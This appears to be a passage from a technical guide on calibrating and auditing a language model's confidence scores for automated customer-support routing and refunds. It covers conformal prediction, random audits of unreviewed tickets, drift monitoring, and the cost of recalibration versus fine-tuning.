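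How well a calibration map works on new cases depends on how similar they are to the cases used to fit it. Zhuang and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to 2,257 search results from a 2019 test and applied it to results from 2021, which came from a new collection of texts. Before the correction, only 66% of the results that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. The map cut Jev's ECE from 0.211 to 0.100 and its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147. On four collections from other fields, including news and COVID-19 research, the same map raised the average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. Those collections also used a looser standard of relevance, which could account for part of the increase. The standard for a correct decision also changes when a shop changes its refund policy.

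### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes the common "split" version, which uses a separate set of labelled cases. Suppose the shop has 19 labelled tickets and wants the right team to be in the set for 90% of new ones:

1. For each labelled ticket, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right team. A high value means that the model did badly.
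2. Sort the 19 values and take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18. Say it is 0.75.
3. For a new ticket, include every team with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

The headphones ticket, with 0.78 for billing, 0.20 for shipping and 0.02 for technical, gets the set {billing}. A ticket with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets {billing, shipping}. The code could route the first ticket and send the second to a person.

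The method works because the new ticket's value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 old values, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities or any assumption about the model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee holds on average over tickets and over possible samples of labelled tickets. The true rate for the shop's particular cut-off typically differs from 90% by 6 or 7 points if the shop sets it using 19 labelled tickets, and by about 1 point if it uses 500.

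More importantly, the 90% doesn't apply to the tickets that the code acts on. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tickets get a single team and 400 get two or three. If all 400 larger sets contain the right team but only 500 of the single answers are right, the right team is included for exactly 90% of tickets overall. But the code acts only on the 600 single answers, and 100 of those (17%) are wrong.

Some variants try to keep the rate steady across easy and hard cases. *MonoQPM* names Adaptive Prediction Sets as one such method. *Decision-Centric Research* fits a separate cut-off, with a target of 95%, for each of the ten types of decision that its model makes for scientific agents. This prevents good results on easy types from offsetting failures on hard types, though easy decisions can still offset hard ones within a type. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a language model's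 answers to multiple-choice exam questions and found that accuracy was lower when the sets were larger, so set size can be a signal to escalate.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution if the data are exchangeable, meaning that old and new tickets could swap places without changing their joint probability. A strike at the parcel company breaks this assumption because all the strike tickets come after the labelled ones.

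Two well-known methods adapt prediction sets to shifting data. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new ones. This works when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input doesn't, and the developer has to estimate how much the mix has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the working error rate after every case. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. But the developer has to find out quickly whether each set contained the right answer, and a shop rarely learns that for refunds it paid automatically.

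### Auditing the tickets nobody reviews

Once the workflow is live, people label the escalated tickets as part of their job, and nobody labels the rest. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 tickets a month, of which the code handles 6,000 and people handle 4,000:

| | Right among the 6,000 handled by code | Model's answer right among the 4,000 escalated | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Accuracy visible without an audit |
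|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 97% | 75% | 88.2% | 75% |
| January | 92% | 75% | 85.2% | 75% |

A shop that looks only at escalated tickets underestimates the model in October and misses the decline in January. Wrong actions rise from 180 to 480 a month, which costs another $15,000 a month at $50 each. Complaints won't reveal the problem either, because customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about refunds they shouldn't have received.

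A calibration map fitted only to escalated tickets has no data above the threshold, so its corrections there are extrapolations. The code acts only on scores in that range.

The shop can fix this by having the code send a reviewer copies of a random 5% of the tickets it handles. Refunds can go out without waiting for the review. At $2 a ticket, 300 audits cost $600 a month. The shop should expect about 9 errors among them in October and 24 in January, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

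Combining the audited tickets with the escalated ones requires weights, because each audited ticket represents 20 tickets. In October's audit, the model was right on 291 of 300 tickets, and it was right on 3,000 of the 4,000 escalated tickets. Its overall accuracy is therefore (291 × 20 + 3,000) / 10,000, or 88.2%. Without the weights, the result would be 3,291 / 4,300, or 76.5%. Rafe and Das used similar weights because they had deliberately sampled some groups of crash reports more heavily than others.

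Calibrated scores help interpret the audit. If the corrected scores of the 6,000 tickets average 0.97, the shop should expect 180 errors in total and 9 in the audit. Finding far more than 9 means the map is out of date. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that calibration supports estimates of average loss, such as this expected error count, but doesn't make a model useful for individual decisions.

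### Watching for changes between audits

Some warning signs can be tracked without labels, including the share of scores above the threshold, the share of each answer, the share of exact zeros and the number of missing answers. The code can record all of these. If 60% of scores usually clear the threshold, and one week only 55% of 2,500 tickets do, the standard error is about 1 point, so something has changed. The change could be in the customers, the order database or the model. You can't tell from the scores which it is, or whether accuracy has fallen. The scores may also stay the same when accuracy collapses, for example if the shop shortens its return period and forgets to update the policy in the state.

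The scores can also provide an estimate of a new base rate, which the formula for adjusting probabilities needs. Suppose that in testing, a fraud check flagged 81% of fraudulent tickets and 1% of honest ones, and this month it flags 4.2% of all tickets. Then

```
share fraudulent = (0.042 − 0.01) / (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.04
```

This method assumes that fraudulent and honest tickets still look as they did in the test. Adding up Jev's raw probabilities is a worse method. In the Texas data, they averaged 4.8% when the true rate was 2.7%, so summing them would have overestimated the number of events by almost 80%.

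A calibration map applies only to one model version, one wording and one list of options, so the log should record all three with each confidence score. Zhuang and colleagues tried eight wordings of the relevance question on Jev, and the raw Brier scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. Fitting a separate Platt scaling for each wording brought every Brier score within 0.01 of the main wording's 0.147.

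If the shop has kept its labelled tickets along with the full state, it can retest after such a change by sending 1,000 of them through Jev again, which costs about 8 cents at 2,000 tokens each. The labels remain valid as long as the question still means the same thing. But a developer who tries 20 wordings on the same tickets and keeps the best will get an optimistic result, so the final check should use new tickets. Rafe and Das left their weakest questions unchanged because rewriting them to pass on the same labels would have been circular.

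### Recalibrating or training a small classifier

The shop can also use the labelled tickets to fine-tune a small model for its task. Unlike recalibration, this can improve the ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models, including Ibis0, a classifier. Afterwards, Ibis0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally well calibrated (ECEs of 0.021 and 0.024). Ibis0 still had a clearly better Brier score than Claude Opus 5 (0.171 against 0.200). Recalibration had removed most of the error it could, and the rest of that gap came from how well the models separated the cases.

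Labeling is the main cost of recalibration. At $2 a ticket, 600 labels cost $1,200. Simple judgments can cost much less. The 2,416 judgments in the Texas study took about 3.4 hours per coder, and the resulting calibration maps could correct scores for five million reports.

Fine-tuning usually takes more labels, because it adjusts far more than two numbers. If the shop needs 5,000 labels for $10,000 and spends another $2,000 on training and setup, the project costs $12,000. With its best threshold, the decision model cost $1,400 per 1,000 tickets in wrong actions and reviews, because it could handle only 40% of them at 99% accuracy. If the fine-tuned model handles 70% at the same accuracy, that cost falls to $950. At 10,000 tickets a month, the shop saves $4,500 a month and recovers the $12,000 in under three months. At 500 tickets a month, it would take more than four years. Savings on calls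 to Jev can't justify the project, because those calls already cost almost nothing.

The labels may cost less than this, because people already decide the escalated tickets. Those tickets are mostly hard cases, so the training set should also include audited tickets. According to Brom, TypeSafe's customer agreement forbids using its output to train a model that imitates it, so Jev's own answers can't replace the human labels.

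Commercial services automate much of the training. Fireworks documents one that counts the examples of each label, warns if the most common label is more than 50 times as frequent as the rarest, and shows the cost for approval. It holds back 20% of the data and uses it to compare the original and fine-tuned models. Its report covers accuracy but not calibration, so the developer still has to set aside a third group of tickets to recalibrate the new model.

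Fine-tuning is the better choice when volume is high, the answers and the policy rarely change, and the decision model ranks tickets poorly even after the developer has improved the questions. A shop that adds teams or rewrites its refund policy every month is better off with the decision model, because it only has to change the request each time.
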